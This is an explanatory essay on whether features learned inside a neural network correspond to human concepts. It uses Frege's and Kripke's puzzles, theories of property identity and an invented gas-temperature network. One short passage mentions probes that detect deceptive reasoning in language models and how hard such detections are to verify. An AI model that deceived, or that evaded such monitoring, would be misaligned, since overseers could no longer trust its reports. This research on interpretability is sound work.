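# Mapping a learned model's internal concepts onto human concepts of the same property

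## Concepts, properties and learned representations

A machine-learning model that has learned to predict some part of the world represents it in a form that nobody chose, while people describe the same world with their own concepts. Mapping a model's internal concepts onto human ones means claiming that some pattern inside the model corresponds to something a person can name, such as temperature, the edge of an object or the subject of a sentence. Researchers who study neural networks routinely make such claims, but the claims can mean several different things, because two different concepts can be about the same thing. Most of the vocabulary for distinguishing these meanings comes from philosophy.

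### From the morning star to water

The standard case comes from the German mathematician and philosopher Gottlob Frege (1848–1925). Moore, in *Frege's Puzzle and the Meaning of Words*, retells it with an imaginary astronomer who gives the name Hesperus to a bright body seen in the evening and Phosphorus to one seen in the morning, without realising that both are the planet Venus. The astronomer can fully understand both "Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus", yet accept the first, which is trivial, and reject the second, which reports a discovery. If the meaning of a name were just the object it names, the two sentences would mean exactly the same thing.

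Frege's solution was to distinguish two kinds of meaning. The *reference* of a name is what it stands for, here Venus. Its *sense* is the way it presents that thing, which Frege called the *mode of presentation*, such as Venus as the body in the evening sky or as the body in the morning sky. Sense determines reference, so two expressions with the same sense must refer to the same thing, but two expressions that refer to the same thing can differ in sense. Moore concedes that the idea of a mode of presentation is obscure. Later philosophers have taken it to be a description, a pattern of inference, or a way of recognising the object. The puzzle arises on any of these readings, and for thoughts as well as words. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the Babylonian astronomers, who had two concepts of Venus without knowing that both were of the same object.

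Substances, like objects such as Venus, can be thought of under different concepts. Water is H₂O, but a person can think about water without ever having heard of hydrogen. *Properties, Concepts and Empirical Identity* (Unwin, 2021) describes this identity as an empirical truth, not a conceptual one. Many philosophers extend the idea to properties. They hold that heat is the same property as molecular kinetic energy, although the concepts differ, since someone ignorant of science can have a concept of heat without a concept of molecules. Unwin accepts that the concepts differ but thinks the identity of the properties is far more controversial than the identity of water and H₂O, and philosophers have not agreed on the criteria for deciding such cases.

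### Properties, extensions and concepts

A *property* is a way things can be. For example, a stone, a bag of sugar and a guinea pig may all weigh one kilogram (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Properties*). Weighing one kilogram is then a property they share, whatever anyone thinks about them. In a broader sense of the word, nearly every meaningful predicate stands for a property, including "disliked by Socrates". Hilary Putnam, in *On properties* (1979), held that philosophers had confused an old, predicate-like notion of property with the notion of a physical property or physical magnitude, such as temperature, mass or pressure.

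The *extension* of a concept is the set of actual cases to which it applies. Two concepts are *co-extensive* when they apply to exactly the same cases. Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* gives the example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". If every creature that has one organ also has the other, the two terms have the same extension but still differ in meaning. The properties seem to differ too, because an animal with a heart and no kidneys is conceivable. Extensions can even coincide by accident. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a world in which all the spheres, and only the spheres, have a mass of exactly one gram. Being a sphere is still a different property from having that mass. Such accidental matches can easily occur in a training set, since it contains only the cases that somebody recorded.

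The word "concept" has several senses. Frege complained that its sense was "sometimes psychological, sometimes logical", a remark quoted at the start of *The Ontology of Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2007). *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls concepts the building blocks of thoughts and gives three main options for what they are: mental representations, abilities, or Fregean senses. On the first option, which extends most naturally to machines, a concept is a representation that a person or a model uses to pick something out and reason about it. Two concepts *co-refer* when they pick out the same object or property.

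The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes two senses in which a concept can pick something out. In the semantic sense, the concept refers to something, and in the psychological sense, a thinker uses it to classify things. She can be mistaken only when classifying. A patient who believes that arthritis can occur in the muscles, and so classifies a pain in her thigh as arthritis, is wrong, but her concept still refers to arthritis. The encyclopedia also distinguishes a concept from the information a person stores with it, which it calls her *conceptions*, so people who disagree a good deal about birds can still be thinking about birds.

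### From input to activations

A neural network is a function that turns an input into an output using many adjustable parameters, called weights. The input is a list of numbers, such as codes for words or instrument readings. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds the products in many combinations, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. The results are the layer's *activations*. The next layer takes them as its input, and so on until the last layer produces the output. In training, an algorithm compares the output with the correct answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this thousands or millions of times. Nobody decides what the activations between the input and the output should stand for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research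 on the internal mechanisms of networks, makes the same point that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

If a layer has *d* activations, each input corresponds to a point in a space of *d* dimensions, called the activation space. Many individual units, or neurons, respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers often look for meaning in directions in this space instead. A direction *w* is a list of *d* numbers, and so is *h*, the activations that an input produces. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a single number, *w·h*, which measures how far the input lies along that direction.

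A *feature* is a candidate unit of internal representation, usually a direction in the model's activation space. Barez and colleagues say a feature belongs to a concept only if its activation predicts the presence of the concept and is also causally relevant to it, so that strengthening or suppressing the feature changes how the model behaves. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a labelled property off the activations, tests only the first condition. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that meets both conditions may still be only one of several structures the model uses to represent the concept.

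A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that a model infers to explain its observations. A doctor who concludes from a fever and a cough that a patient has a virus is inferring a latent variable, the infection. A network has no separate place to store such quantities, so if it has inferred one, some pattern in its activations must encode it.

### A gas in a sealed vessel

An invented example shows how these ideas apply. A cylinder contains a fixed quantity of argon, and a piston seals it. Instruments record the pressure, the volume and the power of a heater, and a thermometer supplies one more column of data, with the heading "temperature". Researchers train a network to predict the next record from the previous ones. Somewhere in the middle of the network they find a direction whose value, *z*, rises while the heater is on and falls as the vessel cools. They write "temperature" next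 to it. (The piston matters, because in a rigid vessel the pressure would rise and fall in proportion to the temperature and would be one more thing that *z* could stand for.)

*z* might correspond to at least three human concepts: the temperature of the gas, the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, and the reading of the thermometer. Argon's molecules are single atoms, and the kinetic energy here is translational, meaning the energy of their motion through space relative to the vessel.

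Temperature and mean kinetic energy go together because of how a gas pushes on its container. Daniel Bernoulli worked out the approach in the eighteenth century, before chemists had settled that matter consists of atoms, as the account in UCF Pressbooks' *The Kinetic Theory of Gases* has it. One averages the force of countless molecules striking the walls. The result, in UCF Pressbooks' *Temperature, Kinetic Theory, and the Gas Laws*, is

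PV = (1/3) N m ⟨v²⟩

where P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, m the mass of one molecule and ⟨v²⟩ the average of the squared speeds. The ideal gas law relates the same product to the temperature T:

PV = NkT

Setting the right-hand sides equal and cancelling N leaves (1/3) m ⟨v²⟩ = kT. Multiplying both sides by 3/2 gives the mean translational energy of a molecule:

(1/2) m ⟨v²⟩ = (3/2) kT

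The constant k is Boltzmann's constant, which is exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin according to BIPM's *SI unit* page for the kelvin. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the mean energy is about 6.21 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Properties* (1999) gives having a temperature of 300 kelvin and having this mean molecular kinetic energy as the stock example of a scientific identity between properties. The derivation holds for a classical ideal gas, in which the temperature cannot change without the mean energy changing too.

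Unlike the other two quantities, the thermometer reading is a state of an instrument, not of the gas. It is also close to how people first learn about temperature. XYZ Homework's *Kinetic Theory*, a section of an introductory physics textbook, introduces temperature as what one measures with a thermometer and discusses molecules afterwards. The reading agrees with the other two quantities only as long as the thermometer works.

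| State of the vessel | Temperature | Mean translational energy | Thermometer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater off, thermometer working | 300 K | 6.21 × 10⁻²¹ J | 300 K |
| Heater on, thermometer working | 400 K | 8.28 × 10⁻²¹ J | 400 K |
| Heater on, thermometer stuck | 400 K | 8.28 × 10⁻²¹ J | 300 K |

If all the thermometers in the training records work, the three quantities differ in the data only by a change of units, so any correlation the researchers find between *z* and one of them will also hold for the others. Barez and colleagues use "concept" to mean a distinct, reusable unit of information that may or may not have a human name. That definition does not settle which concept the network has, because in this gas the temperature and the mean energy carry exactly the same information about every record, and it is unclear whether that makes them one unit or two.

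### What "z is temperature" may claim

The researchers could mean their label as a claim of *label match*, *same reference* or *same concept*. Label match means that the values of *z*, after rescaling, agree with those in the column headed "temperature", including in records not used in training. Same reference means that *z* refers to the property people refer to when they talk about the temperature of the gas. Same concept means that *z* also presents that property in the way the human concept does and has the same role in reasoning.

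A learned variable *z* can match human labels without referring to the property they label. Suppose a gas heats and cools so slowly that the last thermometer reading predicts the next one very well, and *z* only copies the last reading. Then *z* matches the column of readings almost perfectly. If the thermometer sticks at 300 kelvin while the heater takes the gas to 400, *z* stays at 300, even though the product of pressure and volume has risen by a third and the network receives both pressure and volume as inputs.

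A laboratory assistant fooled by the same thermometer would still be thinking about temperature, so a single wrong value cannot distinguish an error about temperature from a correct report of something else. The rest of her behaviour shows that her error is about temperature, because she would change her mind if she looked at the pressure gauge or burned her hand on the cylinder. The copied *z* does not depend on the other instruments and is used only to forecast the next reading, so little connects it with the gas. Theories of reference disagree about how much connection reference requires.

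Different concepts can refer to the same property. Suppose the instruments also record the speeds of a sample of atoms, and the network squares these speeds, averages them, multiplies by half the mass of an atom and uses the result, *z*, to predict how hard the gas will push on the piston. A stuck thermometer would not affect this *z*. If the temperature of the gas and its mean translational energy are one property, *z* refers to temperature. But people also apply the concept of temperature to soup, iron bars and feverish children, and they expected two bodies left in contact to end up equally warm before anyone had a theory of molecules. The network does not use *z* in either of these ways. Frege's test also separates the human concepts of temperature and mean molecular energy, because a person can accept that a gas is at 300 kelvin and doubt that its molecules have a mean energy of 6.21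 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

This case assumes that temperature and mean energy are one property. A philosopher who counts them as two will reply that *z* refers to mean energy, and so does not refer to the same property as the human concept of temperature. More measurements on the same gas will not settle the disagreement, because the two quantities always vary together there. Real networks may also be harder to classify. If a network computed *z* from the product of pressure and volume, *z* would be proportional to temperature by the gas law and to mean energy by Bernoulli's formula, and the arithmetic alone would fit both descriptions equally well.

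A *z* can match the labels poorly because it tracks the gas temperature correctly, so the other claims do not simply build on label match. When researchers test the network on records that include the stuck thermometer, a *z* that follows the gas will be 400 where the column has 300. The score will count this as an error of 100 kelvin, while a *z* that copies the thermometer will get a perfect score.

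These distinctions matter to anyone who relies on the label. Suppose an engineer wires *z* to a safety switch that turns off the heater at 450 kelvin. If *z* is a copy of the thermometer's reading, the switch adds nothing to the thermometer and fails when it fails, which is when a second source is needed. If *z* is the mean energy of the atoms, the switch works. The engineer would still be wrong to treat *z* as the ordinary concept of temperature and expect the network to predict what happens when the hot cylinder touches a cold block of iron, because *z* has no value for iron.

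Labels on language models carry the same risk. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe that detects deceptive reasoning, where researchers still need targeted interventions to find out whether a detection is a false alarm. In the gas example, researchers can disable the thermometer and watch *z*, but for deception it is much harder to identify the equivalent of the thermometer, or to disable it without also changing whether the model deceives.

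## When two descriptions pick out one property

A network that computes the mean energy of the molecules in a gas represents the gas's temperature only if "temperature" and "mean molecular energy" pick out one property. Philosophers disagree about when two descriptions do this. The loosest criterion requires only that both descriptions fit the same actual things, while the strictest requires that they have the same meaning.

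### Actual cases and possible cases

The loosest criterion fails on creatures with a heart and creatures with kidneys, an example from the American philosopher W. V. Quine. By that criterion, having a heart is the same property as having kidneys as long as every creature with one has the other, even though hearts pump blood and kidneys filter it. Whether they are the same property would also depend on accidents of natural history, since a single species with a heart but no kidneys would make them different properties.

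In *Non-Naturalism*, Suikkanen explains how the philosopher David Lewis avoided this result. Lewis took a property to be the set of all its possible instances, including those that never exist. Having a heart and having kidneys are therefore distinct properties, because a possible animal with a heart but no kidneys belongs only to the first set. This view gives a *modal criterion*, on which properties are the same when nothing could have one without the other.

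Moberger (2020), in *Hume's Dictum and Metaethics*, argues that this "could" must cover every metaphysically possible situation, meaning every way things could have been. If two properties are identical, nothing in any of these situations can have one without the other. If only the laws of nature keep two properties together, there may be possible situations with different laws where something has one without the other, which identity rules out.

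The modal criterion is simple and keeps the number of properties down. Suikkanen reports that its defenders Frank Jackson and Bart Streumer worry that without it there would be absurdly many properties, because we can coin endless predicates that apply to the same things in every possible case. Their opponents answer that only some of these predicates pick out different properties, but they must then explain which ones do.

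Several examples count against the criterion. The number two is necessarily both the only even prime number and the positive square root of four. Yet these seem to be different facts about it, since only one involves the number four. Under the criterion, being a round square and being a triangular square are also one property, because nothing could have either. Moberger thinks that such examples together make a good case for finer distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) defines a distinction as *hyperintensional* when it separates contents that are necessarily equivalent. Even Jackson called necessary co-extension a "strong but not apodictic" reason for identifying properties, meaning that it falls short of proof (quoted in Stratton-Lake's *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction*, 2018).

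### Sober's triangle machine

Triangles are the best-known test of the modal criterion. A closed straight-sided figure with three angles must have three sides, and vice versa, so the criterion treats being triangular and being trilateral as one property. In 1982 the philosopher Elliott Sober used an imaginary machine to argue that they are two. *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory* (Marshall 2022) examines this machine in detail.

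The machine has two detectors in series. The figure detector passes a piece of wire only if the wire forms a closed figure with straight sides. The angle detector passes straight-sided wire only if it has three angles, and ignores the number of sides. It would pass an open zigzag of four segments, which has three angles, and stop a closed figure with four sides. Someone feeds in a triangular wire, and both detectors pass it. Sober's argument then runs as follows:

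1. The wire's being a closed straight-sided figure with three angles caused the machine to output it.
2. The wire's being a closed straight-sided figure with three sides did not cause this.
3. If one fact caused something that another did not, they are different facts. (This applies Leibniz's law, the principle that identical things share all their features.)
4. If being triangular and being trilateral were one property, the wire's having the one would be the same fact as its having the other.
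5. Therefore being triangular and being trilateral are two properties.

Marshall replies that the two detectors respond to different aspects of the wire at different times. The figure detector first responds to its being closed and straight-sided, and the angle detector then responds only to its having three angles. The safest description is therefore that two facts jointly caused the output: the wire was a closed straight-sided figure, and it had three angles. A defender of the modal criterion can accept this, because having three angles and having three sides are different properties on any criterion, as the open zigzag shows. Sober needs the stronger claim that a single combined fact about angles caused the output and the combined fact about sides did not.

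This is hard to show without assuming that the modal criterion is false. Suppose that whenever two facts jointly cause something, their combination causes it too. Then the combined fact about angles caused the output, but a defender of the criterion will say that the combined fact about sides is the same fact, so it also caused the output. A counterfactual test does not help either. If the wire had not been a closed, straight-sided figure with three sides, one of the detectors would have stopped it, and the same is true with "three angles" in place of "three sides".

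Sober's supporters could add the converse principle, that whenever a combined fact causes something, its parts jointly cause it. Marshall points out that, on the modal criterion, the fact that Suzy throws a rock is the same as the fact that she throws it and either throws it or does not. Under the principle, the trivial fact that she either throws it or does not would then be among the causes of the broken window. Anyone who accepts the principle therefore has to give up the modal criterion because of this example alone, without needing the machine.

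One might object that the two facts obviously differ, since one involves angles and the other involves sides. Marshall replies that this assumes facts are structured like sentences, when they might be more like pictures. Any picture of a closed, straight-sided wire with three angles is also a picture of one with three sides.

Marshall's reply defeats one argument that being triangular and being trilateral are two properties, but it doesn't prove that they are one. It also gives a reason for caution in interpreting learned models. If a network computes "closed and straight-sided" in one layer and "three angles" in another, finding both steps would show researchers how it detects triangles, but wouldn't by itself show that its output represents being triangular rather than being trilateral.

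### Causal powers and meanings

Sober assumed that properties that cause different things are different properties. Sydney Shoemaker gave a general account of this connection in *Causality and Properties* (1980). On his account, a property is what it is because of what it contributes to the powers of the things that have it. That contribution can depend on a thing's other properties. For example, a knife-shaped object can cut wood if it is made of steel, but not if it is made of butter. Having a heart and having kidneys contribute different powers, so on this account they are different properties.

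Philosophers who appeal to causes still disagree about triangles. Suikkanen lists Shoemaker among those who think each supposed pair of properties is really one property, while Sober thinks there are two. Peter Achinstein used causation to argue against the modal criterion in 1974, before Sober, but Marshall finds Sober's reply to Achinstein convincing. The causal criterion also has trouble with numbers. Being the only even prime doesn't give the number two the power to cause anything, and neither does being the square root of four. The criterion is more useful for physical magnitudes, which have effects that people can measure.

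A test based on sameness of meaning would distinguish triangularity from trilaterality, but it would also distinguish water from H₂O. Putnam's *On properties* rejects this test for physical properties. If two descriptions had to be synonymous to pick out one property, nobody could discover that two physical magnitudes were the same, because the meanings of the descriptions would already settle the question. Polcyn (2007), in *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts*, gives the example of alcohol and CH₃CH₂OH, which are one substance even though a person can recognise it under one description and not the other.

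### How a discovery can be necessary

If meanings do not settle such identities, people have to discover them. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that an identity discovered this way still could not have been false. Everything is necessarily identical with itself, so heat is necessarily identical with heat. If heat is molecular motion, whatever is true of heat is true of molecular motion, so molecular motion is also necessarily identical with heat. People still need evidence to find out whether heat is molecular motion.

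Kripke also explained why such identities seem accidental. People first pick out heat by the sensation it produces, and molecular motion could have existed without producing that sensation. In that situation, Kripke said, heat would exist but feel different, or not be felt at all. Putnam argued similarly that a liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition would not be water.

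The argument requires terms that refer to the same thing in other possible situations. "The intoxicating component of beer and wine" can refer to something else, because brewers might have used some other drug. It is therefore a contingent truth that CH₃CH₂OH is the intoxicating component of beer and wine, although alcohol is necessarily CH₃CH₂OH.

Stratton-Lake points out that chemists discovered the nature of water by investigating the substance and finding the composition that samples of it share. They then inferred from this that "water" and "H₂O" apply to the same things in every possible case. A perfect match between two columns of data is weaker evidence, because it shows only that two quantities go together in those records, not what they have in common.

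Anyone who proposes an identity must also account for apparent differences between the two sides. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bernard Molyneux, "The Logic of Mind-Body Identification"* describes three ways to do this. If *a* seems to have a feature that *b* lacks, someone who holds that *a* is *b* must attribute the feature to *b* as well, stop attributing it to *a*, or identify it with a feature that *b* already has. For example, heat spreads from a hot poker to cold water, and one can attribute the same behavior to molecular energy, because fast molecules lose energy on average when they collide with slow ones. The warm feeling belongs to the person who holds the poker, so one can stop attributing it to the heat.

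Some apparent differences between properties may only be differences in how people think about them. In the discussion on The Brains Blog, István Aranyosi describes John, who wants to be a dollar millionaire but has no wish to be a Lebanese pound billionaire, though the two come to the same net worth. John's desires show that the two concepts differ. The example works less well as a case of a single property, because a million dollars equals a billion pounds only at an exchange rate of a thousand pounds to the dollar. When the rate changes, a person can be one without being the other.

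Polcyn is less sure that properties can be identical as a matter of discovery. With alcohol, one concept presents the substance through an accidental feature, its effect on drinkers, and the discovery links that feature to the chemistry. The philosopher Brian Loar held that a discovery is possible even when both concepts present a property by its own nature, because the concepts can have different roles in thought. Polcyn finds this unintelligible. The dispute matters most for conscious experience, where there may be no accidental feature to appeal to, and less for heat, which people first know through its effects.

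### Finding what fills a role

David Lewis showed in the early 1970s how a theory can lead to an identity without anyone adding it as a separate hypothesis. Suppose we write down everything a theory claims about temperature and replace the word "temperature" with a blank. The result describes a role, and we define temperature as whatever fills it. If experiments then show that a certain magnitude fills the role, it follows logically that temperature is that magnitude.

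The role of temperature can be described roughly in three parts. Bodies left in contact end up with equal values, energy passes from the body with the higher value to the one with the lower, and in a dilute gas the value is proportional to the pressure times the volume. In a classical gas, such as the argon in the earlier example, the mean translational energy of the atoms fills this role, apart from a constant factor that sets the units.

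However, a role may not pick out a unique magnitude. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, makes this objection to Jackson, who defined moral terms by a method like Lewis's. If a role is weak enough that something is bound to fill it, several things may fill it. For example, the cube of temperature also fills the first two parts of the role for temperature, because bodies in contact end up with equal cubes and energy flows from the larger cube to the smaller. This is harmless, because a body at 300 kelvin is in the same state whether one records 300 or its cube. The role for temperature causes more trouble because different magnitudes fill it in different kinds of matter.

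### Temperature outside the gas

Statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of matter in bulk from its microscopic parts, defines temperature without mentioning molecules or motion:

1/T = ∂S/∂E

Here E is the energy of a system and S its entropy. The right-hand side is the rate at which entropy rises as the system gains energy while its volume and number of particles stay the same. Entropy is given by S = k ln Ω, where k is Boltzmann's constant and Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements compatible with the state of the system as a whole. A cold system gains more entropy than a hot one from the same small amount of energy.

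To see why this quantity behaves as temperature should, put bodies A and B in contact and let a small amount of energy dE pass from B to A. The entropy of A rises by dE/T_A and that of B falls by dE/T_B. The total changes by

dS = dE (1/T_A − 1/T_B)

which is positive if A is colder. States with more entropy correspond to overwhelmingly more arrangements, so energy keeps flowing from the hotter body to the colder one until their temperatures are equal. Nothing in this argument depends on what the bodies consist of.

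For a classical gas of N single atoms, the number of arrangements grows in proportion to V^N E^(3N/2), because each atom can move in three directions. Taking the logarithm gives

S = Nk ln V + (3/2) Nk ln E + constant

Differentiating with respect to E gives 1/T = 3Nk/(2E), so E/N = (3/2)kT. This is the formula from kinetic theory, but here it follows from counting the arrangements of one kind of system, and other kinds give other formulas.

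An oven with all the air pumped out still contains thermal radiation. The entropy of radiation is proportional to V^(1/4) E^(3/4), so its energy is proportional to VT⁴. Doubling the temperature multiplies the radiation's energy by sixteen but only doubles the energy of argon. Photons, the particles of radiation, have no mass, so the formula (1/2)m⟨v²⟩ does not describe their energy. Using the mean energy per photon instead gives about 2.7kT, compared with 1.5kT for an argon atom.

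The electrons that carry current in copper differ far more. No two of them can occupy the same quantum state, so most must be in high-energy states even close to absolute zero. Their mean kinetic energy is roughly a hundred times that of argon atoms at room temperature, and it hardly changes as the copper cools.

| System at 300 K | Mean energy of motion per particle | As a multiple of kT |
|---|---|---|
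| Argon gas | 6.21 × 10⁻²¹ J | 1.5 |
| Radiation in an empty oven | 1.12 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 2.7 |
| Conduction electrons in copper | about 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | about 160 |

Some systems have a temperature that does not come from motion at all. Take N magnetic atoms fixed in a crystal, each with either a lower energy or one higher by ε, and let n of them have the higher energy. Counting arrangements gives

T = ε / (k ln((N − n)/n))

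If a quarter of the atoms have the higher energy, T is ε/(k ln 3). If more than half do, adding energy reduces the number of arrangements, so the logarithm and the temperature are both negative. Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced such a state in 1951 with atomic nuclei in a crystal of lithium fluoride. Its temperature can't be a mean kinetic energy, because mean kinetic energy is never negative.

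A gas can also have a mean kinetic energy without having a temperature in the strict sense. If every atom happened to have exactly the same speed, the gas would not be in equilibrium, and it would have no temperature until collisions had spread the speeds out.

### One property or several?

As general properties, temperature and mean kinetic energy therefore fail even the loosest criterion, since some actual systems have the same temperature but different mean kinetic energies. By Kripke's argument, a true identity holds in every possible situation, so one actual exception is enough to refute a proposed identity. The identity can still be claimed, but only for classical systems in equilibrium.

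One response is that the word "temperature" covers several properties, one for gases, another for radiation and so on. Lewis took a similar view of pain, which he thought could be one physical state in humans and another in imaginary Martians. The alternative is that temperature is a single property, defined by 1/T = ∂S/∂E, which different microscopic states realise in different systems.

Treating temperature as a single property explains more. Argon, copper and radiation at 300 kelvin exchange no net energy when they are in contact, and the definition of temperature gives one reason that applies to all of them. Without a single property, each pair would need a separate explanation, and their agreement would look like a coincidence. What a temperature contributes may depend on what has it, just as what a shape contributes depends on the material in Shoemaker's knife example. This is how argon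 and radiation can share a property with fixed causal powers even though argon at 300 kelvin pushes on a piston far harder than radiation does.

Even if temperature is one property, the restricted claim leaves open whether two descriptions of a gas pick out the same property. One is being a classical gas in equilibrium at 300 kelvin, and the other is being a classical gas in equilibrium whose atoms have a mean energy of 6.21 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Anything that fits one description must fit the other, since "classical" already includes the mechanics that the derivation depends on. The modal criterion therefore counts them as one property, but those who count being triangular and being trilateral as two properties can also count two here.

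### What a mapping needs

If researchers only want to predict the temperature of a gas from a model's internal value *z*, they need *z* and the temperature to agree in the cases they will encounter. Agreement in the training records is some evidence of that, but the records are only a sample. Whether *z* stands for temperature or for mean energy makes no difference to a forecast about argon.

Reasoning about changed conditions, such as replacing the argon with radiation, requires *z* and the temperature to agree even in cases that may never occur. Under the laws of nature, they must correspond across all the changes under consideration and have the same effects. They need not agree in worlds with other laws. A *z* that tracks mean molecular energy is good enough for heating or compressing argon. It fails for radiation or magnetic crystals, and for electrons in copper it would give a temperature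 of more than 30,000 kelvin in a block at room temperature.

A claim that *z* represents the same property that people call temperature must meet at least the modal criterion. One possible *discordant case*, in which something has one of the two candidate properties but not the other, is enough to refute it. If there is no such case, a defender of the modal criterion will accept the identity, but a philosopher who draws finer distinctions will ask for a further argument. For a physical magnitude, the most useful further requirement is sameness of causal powers, because researchers can test it. Requiring sameness of meaning would be too strict, because a model could then represent temperature only in ways that people had already thought of.

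## What makes two concepts different

A network can represent temperature without having the human concept of it, so researchers need a way to distinguish concepts as well as properties. Philosophers usually start with a test drawn from Frege's puzzle about Venus.

### Frege's test and Pierre

Two concepts differ if a rational thinker can accept a thought containing one of them while doubting the same thought with the other substituted. An astronomer who accepts that Hesperus is Hesperus but doubts that Hesperus is Phosphorus therefore has two concepts of Venus. The thinker has to be rational because a muddled person can doubt almost anything. Finding one such thinker is enough to show that two concepts differ, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that they are the same.

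Saul Kripke's *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979) describes Pierre, who grows up in France speaking only French, hears about a beautiful city across the Channel, and sincerely says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours without translating. He now says "London is not pretty" but keeps his old opinion, because he does not realise that Londres is the city he lives in. If people believe what they sincerely say, and translation preserves what they say, Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not. Yet he is logical, and he could not discover the contradiction by thinking alone.

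Pierre has two concepts of London by Frege's test. A person who learned the two names together would normally have one, although the names mean the same thing for both of them. The test therefore separates concepts more finely than a dictionary separates meanings, and the number of concepts depends on how a particular thinker has stored what he knows. Ned Block's *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection* describes an extreme case, in which a student learns the French word "chat" twice from a forgetful teacher, each time from the same cats. The student assumes that there are two kinds of animal, then forgets everything about the lessons except that the two kinds differ. He now has two "mental files" containing the same description, and he would learn something if told that a chat in one sense is a chat in the other.

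Block also mentions someone who knows what "fortnight" means but never quite trusts his memory for words, so "A fortnight is 14 days" can be informative to him. Here the test may be detecting doubt about a word rather than a second concept, which means a positive result needs interpretation.

Applying the test to a machine raises a further problem, because the test requires one thinker who has both concepts, and nobody has both the network's *z* and the researcher's concept of temperature. The researcher can form the concept "the quantity this direction tracks" and doubt that this quantity is temperature. Her doubt shows that two of her own concepts differ, but it isn't evidence about the network's concept.

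Inside a single network the test does have a rough counterpart. Suppose the gas network forms one estimate of temperature from pressure and volume, which it uses to forecast the piston, and another from the history of the heater, which it uses to forecast cooling. If researchers change the first estimate and the second stays where it was, the network will forecast a piston pushed by a hot gas and a cooling rate that belongs to a cold one. It is then in much the same position as Pierre. (Language models take sentences as input, so researchers can also give them two names for one thing.)

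### Role, possession and vehicle

Pierre's two concepts have different roles in his reasoning. One leads him to plan a holiday and the other to complain about his street. *Inferential-role* accounts identify a concept with the inferences that lead to it and from it. The main difficulty is that everything a person believes about temperature affects what she infers from a temperature. If every inference counts, no two people share the concept, and one person loses it whenever she learns something new. Block discusses a looser proposal from Stephen Schiffer, in which two people share a concept if their representations have the same meaning and relevantly similar roles, but this requires deciding which similarities are relevant.

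The role of a feature in a network consists of the inputs that drive it and the later activations and outputs that it changes. Researchers can measure all of these, but they have to choose how much of the network's inner working to count as part of the role. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws a similar distinction for explanations of a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. Two networks can likewise match in their outputs alone or in their intermediate steps as well.

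Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) identifies a concept by the conditions a thinker must meet to possess it. To possess the concept "and", a thinker must find it compelling to infer a conjunction from its two claims, and each claim from the conjunction, without deriving these inferences from anything else. People who disagree about nearly everything can meet that condition, so this account avoids the main problem with inferential roles. But Quine's followers doubt that anyone can separate the inferences that make up a concept from those that merely express firm beliefs. For temperature, a plausible condition is expecting bodies in contact to end up with equal values, which a gas network fails to meet if its *z* has no value for iron.

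Jerry Fodor rejected both approaches in *Concepts* (1998). He held that a concept is a symbol in the head that gets its content from a lawful connection with things in the world. The inferences a person draws with it are not part of the concept. On this view, Pierre has two symbols, or *vehicles*, for one city. This easily explains the cases of Pierre and the student of French, but vehicles are hard to compare between people. Fodor wanted people to share concepts, so he relied on content to match concepts between them. If sharing a concept also requires having the same vehicle, and people think in their native languages, then English and French speakers have different concepts of water. Block accepts this result for his own fine-grained notion of a concept, and notes Schiffer's point that this notion departs from the ordinary one.

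The closest thing a network has to a concept's vehicle is a direction in activation space. Training a network again from different random weights generally produces different directions, so if concepts were identified by their vehicles, two networks would hardly ever share one. Concepts with the same vehicle can also refer to different things. In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, David Papineau describes two people who store the same sensory template of a bird, one to think about that bird and the other to think about its species. The first person carries over facts about the individual, such as a missing claw, to the next encounter, while the second carries over facts about the species, such as a diet of seeds.

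The accounts differ on whether three imaginary gas networks have the same concept. Network A computes *z* from pressure and volume, network A′ does the same after retraining from new random weights, and network B computes *z* from the speeds of the atoms. All three use *z* to make the same forecasts.

| Account | A and A′ | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential role, judged by outputs | Same concept | Same concept |
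| Inferential role, including the steps | Same concept | Different concepts |
| Possession conditions | Neither has the concept of temperature | Neither has the concept of temperature |
| Vehicle | Different concepts | Different concepts |

When an interpretability paper reports "the same concept" in two models, readers learn very little unless it also states which kind of sameness it measured.

### Phenomenal concepts

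The most studied example of two very different concepts said to refer to the same property comes from the philosophy of mind. A *phenomenal concept* is a concept of an experience in terms of what it is like to have it. Physicalists hold that an experience of red is a brain state, so on their view the phenomenal concept of that experience and some concept from neuroscience must refer to the same property.

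Frank Jackson argued against physicalism in 1982 with the story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen black, white and grey. When she first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that the physical facts had left something out. Brian Loar replied that she acquires a new concept of a property she already knew about. Papineau reports that most materialists now accept, as dualists do, that phenomenal concepts exist, though they disagree about what such concepts are.

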